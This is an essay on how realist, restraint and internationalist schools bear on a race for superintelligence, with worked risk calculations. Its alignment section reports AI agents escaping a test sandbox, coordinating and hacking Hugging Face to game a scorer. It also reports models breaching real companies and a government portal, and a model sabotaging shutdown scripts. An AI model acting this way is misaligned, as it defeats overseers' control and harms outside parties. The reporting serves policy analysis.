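# Realism, restraint and internationalism: what each foreign policy school implies for frontier AI safety

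## The three schools and the choice that superintelligence poses

Realism, restraint and liberal internationalism are schools of foreign policy thought that start from different assumptions about power and trust. For decades, their followers have given governments, above all the American one, conflicting advice about alliances, wars and nuclear weapons. They now have to work out what those assumptions imply for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

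The hardest case is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but some strategists expect the first country that does to gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate or disarm its rivals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that this prospect could set off a race between the United States and China. They add that, unlike in older arms races, the winner might lose control of what it had built. A government that expects a decisive advantage but also fears losing control can try to build superintelligence first and accept that danger, or hold back and risk that a rival builds it instead.

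### Realism, offensive and defensive

Realism is a theory of how states behave under anarchy, which in international relations means the absence of any authority above states. A government facing an invader can't call the police, as a shopkeeper can on a thief, so it has to protect itself. Kenneth Waltz gave this idea its modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise his picture as a self-help system, in which states must stand ready to defend themselves and security is "the highest end". Friendly relations do little to change this, because without an external authority "a state cannot be sure that today's friend will not be ...", as Waltz wrote in a later article quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism*.

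Realists disagree about how much power a state should want. Waltz thought anarchy pushes states to preserve the existing balance of power, so later scholars count him as a defensive realist. Defensive realists think states seek security, and that grabbing for power often reduces it. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, disagreed in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argued that states seek as much power as they can because they can never be sure of others' intentions, and called this theory offensive realism.

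Karkour (2026), in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*, lists the five assumptions behind Mearsheimer's argument. The international system is anarchic. States have the means to attack one another. No state can be certain what another intends. Survival is a state's first goal. States are rational, in the sense that they understand their surroundings and think strategically about how to survive in them. Together, these assumptions give every great power, even one that is neither greedy nor cruel, a reason to fear the others and to conclude that the safest position is the strongest one. Dominating the whole world would be ideal, but Mearsheimer thinks that is virtually impossible, so the realistic aim is to dominate one's own region and stop any rival from dominating another.

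The defensive answer draws on Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The article predates the label "defensive realism", but Jervis's reasoning places him in that school. He starts from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag together and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, yet each may still chase the rabbit because he cannot be sure of the rest. States face the same problem and a worse one, the security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safer makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, whatever the British intended.

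Mearsheimer therefore sees a reason to get ahead, while Jervis sees a trap that leaves everyone worse off and asks what makes it easier to escape. Realists of both kinds tend to focus on relative gains, meaning how much one state gains compared with its rival, rather than on how much both gain. A deal that makes two countries richer can still look bad to one of them if the other ends up stronger.

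Karkour quotes Mearsheimer as calling his theory mainly descriptive but also prescriptive, since it sets out the best way to survive in a dangerous world. Separating description from prescription is useful with AI, because a person can accept the forecast that great powers will race for superintelligence and still think the race a disaster.

### Restraint

Restraint is a strategy in which the United States defends a narrow set of interests with fewer commitments and less use of force. Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, made the best-known case for it in *Restraint* (2014). Advocates of restraint usually argue against primacy, the strategy of keeping the United States the strongest power in the world.

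*AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen's paper for the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), traces most versions of restraint to defensive realism. On this view, the United States is already very safe, and its nuclear weapons make it safer still. Military engagements abroad are therefore unnecessary at best and dangerous at worst, and alliances can drag the country into other countries' wars. A rival's gain matters only if it is large enough to threaten American security, a much higher bar than primacy sets.

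Because realism explains how states behave and restraint recommends policy, one person can hold both. Mearsheimer, for example, rejects what Karkour calls "hubristic wars", such as the American wars in the Middle East, and restrainers would largely agree. But in his theory great powers also check any rival that comes close to dominating its own region, so he may well disagree with restrainers about China.

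### Liberal internationalism

Liberal internationalism is both a theory that institutions, rules and ties among democracies make lasting cooperation possible, and a strategy for governments to build them. Internationalists accept that the international system is anarchic, but they think states can do a good deal about the effects.

John Ikenberry of Princeton University set out the school's history and mechanics in *A World Safe for Democracy* (2020). Quillette's *The Liberal-International Order Will Survive* recounts that he gives much attention to the failure of the League of Nations. Woodrow Wilson, the American president who proposed the League, relied on public opinion and moral pressure to keep members in line. States had no clear political, economic or security incentive to cooperate, and the United States never joined. When Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and Italy invaded Abyssinia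 in 1935, condemnation stopped neither country. Ikenberry argues that Wilson's institutions were too thin. For an internationalist, a promise not to build superintelligence would have the same weakness unless it came with incentives to keep it and verification that the other parties were complying.

Realists doubt that more extensive institutions change state behavior enough. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz examined the spread of democracy, growing interdependence and the changing role of institutions, and found no sign that any of them had led states to put international concerns above their own interests. Realists and internationalists can disagree about why the same treaty lasts. A realist will say that it lasts as long as it serves the interests of its strongest members, while an internationalist will say that membership has changed what those interests are.

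### Alignment and loss of control

The weapons discussed so far do not choose their own targets, but advanced AI might. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. This is hard because developers train the system rather than writing those goals into it line by line. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system receives a reward when its output scores well. The reward stands in for what the trainers want, and a capable system may find a way to collect it without doing what they want. Rendall and colleagues add that trainers can see what a system does but largely not why, and that many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training.

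The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a small example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game, always with the coin in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward during training, so nobody could have told which one the agent had learned until the coin moved.

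Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two routes to it: people may hand over control bit by bit, or AI systems may undermine human control in pursuit of their own goals. Misalignment makes the second route more likely, but Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that good enough safeguards might keep even a misaligned system under control.

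The usual explanation for why a machine would resist correction is that it is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. It would not need to be malicious. Rendall and colleagues note that this resembles realist theory, and the resemblance is close. In Mearsheimer's account, states want only to survive, but they end up seeking power because it helps them survive.

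The best-documented incident of 2026 involved models far less capable than a superintelligence. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got onto the internet anyway, exchanged messages through an internal system they had turned into a message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the test problems may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed on the board.

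OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the worst week. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, and that some 700 of those agents took part in the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving the problems. They went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get those answers past it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to evade, so the effort gained them nothing. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its logged reasoning, but the intrusion went ahead.

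OpenAI was slow to notice the attack, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, after Hugging Face had announced a breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

Other cases offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, reported a similar disclosure by OpenAI's competitor. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, and SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* later reported another from January. The original three are harder to interpret because Anthropic's prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, and a model acting on that statement would take real systems for part of the exercise. Australia's government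 also revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare statistics portal in June and reached non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

The Hugging Face case, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", shows that AI agents can get past the limits their developers set, work together at scale and do damage that no person ordered, without their developer noticing for a week. It was not a full loss of control, because OpenAI stopped the test runs and locked away the model chiefly responsible.

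Experts disagree about how likely the full version is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some find even human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. The report itself judged in February that AI systems could not yet operate alone for long enough, but that judgement already looks dated. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of traits such as deception and self-preservation and rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating reflects the quality of the experiments and is not a probability, and the review covers systems only up to mid-2025. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or more.

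### A rough calculation

The calculation below helps illustrate what the schools disagree about. It doesn't come from any of them, although fuller game-theoretic models of the race exist.

Suppose a country must decide whether to build superintelligence first.

- p is the chance that it loses control if it builds.
- r is the chance that control is lost if the rival builds.
- q is the chance that the rival builds if the country holds back.
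- d is how bad the rival's success would be compared with human extinction, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (just as bad).

To keep things simple, count any loss of control as extinction, with a loss of 1, and the country's own safe success as 0. Building first then has an expected loss of p. If the country holds back, it loses nothing unless the rival builds. If the rival does build, either control fails and the loss is 1, or control holds and the loss is d. Building first is the smaller expected loss when

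p < q × (r + (1 − r) × d)

Suppose the country's superintelligence and its rival's would each have a 0.2 chance of causing extinction (p and r), and the rival has a 0.5 chance of building one if the country holds back (q). Building first is then better only if d exceeds 0.25, meaning the country thinks a world under its rival's superintelligence would be more than a quarter as bad as extinction. If an agreement halves q to 0.25, d must exceed 0.75. If q falls as low as p, no value of d justifies building.

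Jervis described a dispute of this kind from the early Cold War. Opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. In the terms used here, they disagreed about d. A restrainer who feels secure will tend to put d low, and a believer in primacy will put it high. Offensive realism implies a high q, because a rival that fears for its survival will not remain passive, while internationalists think institutions can lower q.

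The theories don't provide values for p and r, which depend on how hard alignment is. A strategist has to get them from somewhere else or assume them, and the assumed values strongly affect the conclusion. With p and r at 0.02 instead of 0.2, and q back at 0.5, building first is the better choice once d passes about 0.02, so someone who thinks alignment is easy will want to race against almost any rival.

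The calculation leaves out a good deal, most of which counts against racing. It ignores war, though a rival that expected to be dominated might strike first. It assumes that a country that tries to build first will succeed. If that country has a one-in-five chance of losing the race, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.25 to about 0.42, and if it is as likely to lose as to win, racing is never the better choice. The calculation also treats p as fixed. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing raises the danger, because it takes time and money from safety research and tempts developers to loosen their precautions. If racing raises p from 0.2 to 0.3 and r stays the same, the threshold doubles to 0.5.

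### Four policy questions

The choice between building and holding back reaches governments as a set of more ordinary decisions.

- **Chip controls:** should a government try to slow its rivals by denying them compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI?
- **Domestic safety rules:** should it make its own companies take precautions that could cost them part of their lead?
- **Agreements with rivals:** can it strike a bargain with a country it distrusts, and check that the other side is keeping to it?
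- **Loss of control:** how much should it give up in the contest with other states to lower the risk that no state ends up in charge?

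## Offensive realism and primacy: why states would race despite the danger

Offensive realism seems to give the plainest reason to build superintelligence first. Its argument starts from how little one government can know about another. Mearsheimer (2026), in *Why Realism Explains Contemporary Geopolitical Developments Better Than Alternative Theories*, a lecture in Athens, recalled that he and his colleagues in US Air Force intelligence could count Soviet missiles, aircraft and armoured divisions. But they never agreed on what Soviet leaders wanted, because intentions are in people's heads and can change overnight.

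It is harder still to know what a rival will want in twenty years, or who will be running it. Mearsheimer thinks a government must assume the worst and judge the rival by what it could do, because a wrong guess can be fatal under anarchy. Wealth matters as well as weapons, because a rich country can buy weapons later. He therefore opposed helping China grow in the 1990s and 2000s, when most policymakers in Washington expected trade to make it friendly. He thinks any state in China's position would try to dominate its region and would be foolish not to.

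Superintelligence makes this argument more urgent. An economy takes decades to overtake another, which leaves time to find allies and rearm. A lead in AI might become decisive much faster, and a country that waited for proof of its rival's intentions could find itself unable to resist. On this logic, it has to build superintelligence first or stop its rival from doing so, perhaps by cutting off its chips or sabotaging its data centres. If a decisive advantage made it possible to dominate the whole world, great powers would also no longer have to settle for their own region, as the theory otherwise expects. *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* says that only a "misguided state" would pass up a chance at hegemony.

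In the rough calculation, this reasoning gives a high q, the chance that the rival builds if the country holds back. It also puts d, the badness of the rival's success, close to 1, because a state that its rival can disarm survives only as long as the rival allows. If d is exactly 1, the condition for building first shrinks to

p < q

The country should build whenever it thinks its rival's chance of building is higher than its own chance of losing control. If q, the chance that the rival builds, is 0.9, the country would accept almost a 90% chance of human extinction.

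That result depends on treating the state's survival as what matters. Conquest and extinction both end a state, so the theory gives little reason to think one much worse than the other, but the people who live there have very good reason to think extinction much worse. Mearsheimer's own example of what happens to weak states is China's "century of national humiliation", from the 1840s to the 1940s, which China survived before becoming a great power. If d is 0.3 instead of 1, and the rival has a 0.2 chance of losing control (r), the highest p worth accepting falls from 0.9 to about 0.4.

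### What offensive realists have written about AI

Tinnirello (2019), in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, applied Mearsheimer's theory to AI, which he connected with global hegemony. He thought AI would very likely be used in war, and recognised a separate danger that a superintelligence might decide humans were "no longer of use or interest". He responded to both dangers with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

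Offensive realism implies that states will find it very hard to share the benefits of frontier AI. A government that did so would strengthen its rivals, with no assurance that they would share theirs. The theory also implies that states will find it hard to do safety work that takes time, since a rival might use that time to catch up.

*Book Review AI Safety and Security*, a review of the book in which the chapter appeared, objected that the argument could apply to any highly destructive weapon. The objection is fair where the argument concerns hegemony. But an AI, unlike a bomb, might decide that it has no use for its owner, and an account of AI in world politics has to explain what states would do about that possibility.

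Mearsheimer has said little about AI, and he has mostly played it down. When Liu, Zhao and Yang (2024), in *John Mearsheimer says he hopes future China-US ties could prove him wrong*, asked whether AI could end the tragedy of great power politics, he said no. In his view, states compete because they have no "night watchman" to protect them, and AI wouldn't provide one. He did think AI could change how they compete, as nuclear weapons had. Asked about modern technology in Athens, he said that only nuclear weapons had fundamentally affected great-power relations since 1800, and that nothing today looked likely to have anywhere near the same effect.

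Mearsheimer's long-range forecast doesn't seem to depend on AI either. According to India's World's summary of *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer, 2026), he expects that China will not overtake the United States by 2076, partly because China's population is shrinking and ageing while America can grow through immigration. Population would matter much less if machines could do most of the work.

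Mearsheimer does not discuss loss of control in any of these remarks. Nor does he say that a great power must reach superintelligence first, which is an inference from his theory. His answer about the night watchman also leaves out the possibility that a state with a decisive advantage, or a superintelligence that had escaped its makers' control, could make itself the higher authority that he says is missing.

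### The policy case for racing

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, has gone further than Mearsheimer. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI often means AI about as capable as a person, but the commission wanted systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which comes close to superintelligence.

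Congress would fund the programme and let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill orders for them ahead of others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The recommendation set no conditions on alignment or human control.

For *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Axios asked two of the commissioners about the danger of losing control. Michael Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one, but acknowledged that there were "definitely risks along the way". His main answer was about d, although the question was about p. His colleague Randall Schriver worried more about American complacency while China surged ahead.

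Kuiken had also told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report it. This is close to Mearsheimer's reasoning about uncertainty, although neither commissioner used the realist label. Kuiken's assumption also makes a high q hard to revise, because a lack of evidence that China is racing gives little reason to lower it. Some people who know the Chinese industry think q is far lower. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin, talking with Lindsay in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, called the belief that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS".

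Dodge and Hochberg (2026) made the case against an agreement in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a Washington-area think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies. They think China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side ignored it. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which the other signatories knew about and failed to punish, and with the Soviet record on nuclear agreements.

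Offensive realists and advocates of primacy would worry about relative gains even if everyone obeyed an agreement. China is behind the United States in AI models and in the hardware to run them, so a rule that slowed both countries would help China catch up. They expect China to join only if it thinks it will come out ahead.

Dodge and Hochberg also think nobody could verify an AI agreement. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't see from outside whether an AI model is writing a legal brief or a phishing campaign. Dodge and Hochberg therefore want the United States to deny chips, cloud access, manufacturing tools and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, press its allies to do the same, and develop AI "as quickly as possible".

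One problem with this argument is that denying China chips requires much of the same information as verifying a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg point to a Singapore case in which three men allegedly misrepresented where servers with restricted chips were going, and to at least eleven Chinese entities that sought such chips through cloud services. They treat these leaks as evidence that a treaty would be unenforceable, but the leaks also weaken the case for their own policy. If better policing can fix export controls, it can also help treaty inspectors, although they would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

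Dodge and Hochberg also reject Mearsheimer's basic premise that nobody can know a state's intentions. They write that the adversaries' intentions "are clear", and they rest much of their case on the Communist Party's character, whereas Mearsheimer thinks it makes no difference whether China is a democracy. Their aim of "technical overmatch and escalation dominance" makes them supporters of primacy, though they don't call themselves that. Other supporters of an American lead, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, want it partly so that democracies can negotiate from strength.

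Dodge and Hochberg do take up the control problem. They describe a test in which the research group Palisade told several AI models to allow themselves to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 got around the shutdown in seven of 100 runs, and without that instruction it sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100. They conclude that these systems are developing "a mind of their own" and that any arms control framework would have to allow for it. (In a closing note they say that Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section containing this passage.) Yet their recommendations don't address the control problem. If the tests are a sign that p is large, moving as quickly as possible could be the most dangerous policy available, and Dodge and Hochberg don't explain why it isn't.

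### If the winner can't control it

The case for racing assumes that the winner controls what it builds. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* makes this assumption unusually explicit. It imagines two states, the Hegemon and the Challenger, that both seek AGI and care about relative power, as in Mearsheimer's theory. It concludes that AGI would not greatly increase the chance of conflict, but explicitly limits this conclusion to *aligned* AGI.

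Suppose instead that p is 0.8 for both countries and d is still 1. A country should then build first only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will build, whereas a faint suspicion was enough when p was 0.02.

The rival faces the same choice, so it too should hold back unless it is more than 80% sure that the first country will build. Two governments that understood the danger might both hold back, or might both build because each expected the other to. Mearsheimer's five assumptions don't determine which of these would happen. His theory starts from the goal of survival, and although fear of a rival makes a state want power, building something that will probably kill everyone is a poor way to survive.

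An offensive realist could reasonably reply that a government can't see what its rival believes about alignment, any more than it can see the rival's other intentions. The rival may think the chance of disaster is 2% and go ahead. And if the rival is certain to build, racing remains the better choice even when the chance of disaster is 80%, because it leaves a 20% chance of a good outcome, while holding back leaves none.

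But "certain" seems too strong, since Mearsheimer admits that his theory is sometimes wrong. By his own account, American leaders spent years helping China grow rich because they believed liberal theories about trade and institutions. Great powers can therefore act against his advice for a long time, even when the balance of power is at stake. Evidence about alignment could also change what both governments believe, so q depends partly on engineering.

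### AI as the power to fear

Offensive realism treats states as the main actors in world politics, so it leaves out AI systems. But a superintelligence that had escaped human control would fit Mearsheimer's assumptions rather well. No authority would stand above it, it would be able to do harm, and nobody could be sure of its intentions. It would also plan ahead and have reason to preserve itself.

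Mearsheimer said in Athens that a state can't let a rising state grow strong enough to attack it, however friendly the rising state seems. The same reasoning is an argument against building a superintelligence whose goals nobody can check. Such a superintelligence would also be a common threat for the United States and China to balance against.

States may notice this threat too late, because a superintelligence looks like part of its owner's arsenal until it escapes, and other governments will probably fear the owner. Mearsheimer's remarks on cooperation suggest that states would find it hard to put the common threat first. He told Xu-Pan (2024), in *US scholar*, that China and the United States could work together on problems such as nuclear proliferation, but that cooperation would "always be subordinated to the competition".

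A few writers on military AI do treat the AI itself as an actor. In the same book as Tinnirello's chapter, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger argue that an AGI would have reason to build weapons because it would face enemies, including nation states. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press), imagines an American and a Chinese AGI destroying each other. Nearly all advanced technology stops working within hours, and neither country knows which side won. The thought experiment is not evidence that such a war is likely, but in it, winning the race gives neither government control of the war that follows.

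### Whether states will race, and whether they should

Mearsheimer criticises defensive realism for telling states how to behave without explaining what they do. Yet when a member of the Athens audience raised the charge that realism is a self-fulfilling prophecy, he accepted it and restated the theory as advice, saying that "you should behave aggressively and you should maximize your power" and that states have no choice.

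With superintelligence, the prediction that states will race can be right even when the advice to race is wrong, because leaders act on what they believe p is, but whether they should race depends on its true value. If leaders on both sides think p is 0.02, they will probably race. If it is really 0.8, doing so will probably get everyone killed.

Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* finds a contradiction in Henry Kissinger's last book, written with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others. The book predicts that states will rush to build AGI first, and also warns that AI could endanger its creators as much as anyone else. Both can be true, because states have often rushed into things that were bad for them, which is what Mearsheimer means by tragedy.

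Deciding what to do about it is harder. Karkour argues that Mearsheimer's theory offers so little help here that in public Mearsheimer falls back on hope, and he did tell his Chinese interviewers that he hoped to be wrong about their country and his own. His work on rationality offers more help. In Athens he explained that a policy can be rational if it rests on a credible theory and a sound decision-making process, even when he thinks the theory is wrong. By that standard, a government that held back because it had good reason to think it couldn't control a superintelligence would also be acting rationally.

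## Defensive and classical realism: why the same fear can argue for limits

Defensive realists accept much of what Mearsheimer says about fear, but disagree with him about what a frightened government should do, because they count the rival's reaction among the drawbacks of any action. With AI, they would ask how China would react to an America on the verge of superintelligence, and whether anything could make that reaction less dangerous.

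### Why AI makes the security dilemma worse

Jervis thought the strength of the security dilemma depended on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether states can tell the two apart. When attack has the advantage, it is better to strike first, so even a peaceful state has to be ready to do it. When states can tell attack and defence apart, a country can protect itself without frightening others, for example by building a fortress, which can't be used to invade. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and looks just like defence. A state then can't protect itself without threatening others, and can't safely wait to see what they do.

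In computer security, AI seems to help attackers more than defenders for now. Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, points in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* to Mythos, an Anthropic model that found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system that runs many firewalls. Defenders have to find and fix every such flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Ferguson thinks the advantage may shift back to defenders over time. In biology, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

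Nuclear powers worry more about whether they could still retaliate after a first strike. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, but thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence designed them. Even if he is right, a government that fears losing its deterrent could be quick to fire in a crisis.

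Peaceful AI is even harder to tell from threatening AI. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and notes that civilian engineers do most of the work on it. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race because AI is a general-purpose technology. But such a technology can produce a security dilemma without being a weapon. A program that finds software flaws for defenders to fix will also find them for attackers, and a rival abroad can't see which use the program's owner intends.

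Mearsheimer's colleagues in Air Force intelligence could count Soviet missiles, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. Even the tests that developers run on their own models are imprecise and often wrong. A cautious government may therefore overestimate its rival's progress and build more to catch up. Underestimating a rival is also dangerous, since two governments could each expect to win a war because one does not know that the other has already hacked its systems.

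Some people draw the opposite lesson from this uncertainty. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes an essay by Sarah Kreps on how accelerating AGI development could make the world more stable. If the ambiguous period before AGI is the dangerous one, there is a case for getting through it quickly. But other countries would find it hard to distinguish a country that speeds up to end the ambiguity from one that is trying to win.

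Jervis's variables also suggest remedies. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make itself harder to hurt, whoever reaches AGI first. This would shift the advantage towards defence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building assurances into AI hardware. A state could use them to show that its AI work would not upset the balance of power, or at least would not undermine another state's nuclear deterrent.

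### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use defensive realism to argue against the American case for racing. They take two assumptions from that case, that defensive realism is true and that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, and examine what else follows from them. They don't argue for either assumption.

In their account, a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in military power, large enough to defeat nuclear retaliation. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or intervene. But if China concludes that an American superintelligence would put it at America's mercy, it has as good a reason to attack the project as America has to start it. China could strike data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war.

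Katzke and Futerman see three ways to escape this danger, but each weakens the case for racing. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it isn't racing and America has no need to. America might build superintelligence in secret, but its power use, construction and supply chains would probably reveal the project. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but that implies a very close race, in which America has no lead that would give it time to work on safety. Spying weakens the case further, because China will keep up if it can steal the work and has more reason to attack if it can't.

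The argument is weakest on whether China would attack. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over another's apparently harmless data centres. They think an attack would become much more likely during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, if the rival could see it happening. Even a modest chance of such a war is a good reason to reassure China. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States should show restraint for its own benefit, because a preventive war with a near-equal would do it great harm.

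Katzke and Futerman argue that even if nobody attacks, a decisive advantage makes loss of control both more likely and worse, though they take no position on how likely it is. An AI that quickly surpasses every army gives its makers little time to develop ways of controlling it, and if it can defeat every army, it can also defeat theirs. If they do keep control, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of their own country and end American democracy, which the race was meant to protect from China.

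Their worked example shows why a state might still race. In it, the United States is 90% confident that it can control a superintelligence, which leaves a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. The United States therefore builds one, accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% risk.

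The rough calculation assumes a 10% chance that the United States would lose control of a superintelligence it built (p = 0.1), a 20% chance that China builds one (q = 0.2), and that life under a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as extinction (d = 1). If China also has a 10% chance of losing control, the answer changes if Americans think life under a Chinese superintelligence would be less than about 0.44 times as bad as extinction. Even with d at 1, the answer changes if the chance that China builds falls below 10%.

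Katzke and Futerman put their hopes in lowering the chance that China builds, which is why they call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. In a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as Jervis's stag hunt, racing is a country's best choice only if its rival races. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

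With those numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Even inspections that are far from perfect could then be good enough. But the payoffs are only an illustration. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the country would need better than even odds.

The argument also depends on what states want. Katzke and Futerman assume a state that wants to be safe, and building a superintelligence safely would leave it little better off than if nobody had built one. The rough calculation makes the same assumption, because it gives both outcomes a loss of 0. An offensive realist would say that a state also wants dominance, since that is the surest way to be safe. If its chance of losing control is 10%, such a state would race even against a rival that had already stopped, provided it valued dominance at more than about a ninth of the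 loss from extinction. If both states think this way, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

Trust also requires seeing what the rival is doing. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal too much about everything else. By that argument, controlling AI in general looks hopeless. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to control, because it would need the largest data centres and no economy would yet depend on it.

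They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less compute. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The companies working towards superintelligence also sell AI to the public, so an inspector might find both kinds of work in the same building.

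### When racing pays in the game models

Game theorists have tried to work out when a race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it isn't. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that it can be either, despite their title. In their model for RAND, an American research organisation, two countries choose at the same moment between a careful pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI. Whoever comes first gets A and the other gets B. A careful country facing an accelerated one has a chance x of coming first, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such as uncontrolled AI or war. Racing is the best choice, whatever the rival does, when

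(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country has a one-in-four chance of coming first against an accelerating one. The gain is then 2. If the shared cost is less than 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more than 2, two careful countries have no reason to speed up, although two accelerating countries still have no reason to slow down.

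The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they know the technology is unsafe. According to this argument, ignoring the risk of extinction is rational because everyone shares it but only the winner gets the prize. That reasoning holds only if the rival is going to race anyway, because if the rival would have held back, the country that races has created the risk.

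Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Two countries can then keep to a careful pace by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other does. This works best if careful development brings higher returns before AGI and AGI is still far off. As AGI gets closer, the returns from waiting matter less, so an agreement may be easiest to reach early, when leaders have the least evidence that they need one.

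The threat is useless if nobody can detect cheating. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms. In one version of the model, the quality of monitoring must exceed an exact threshold to rule out an outcome in which both firms race until ruin is certain.

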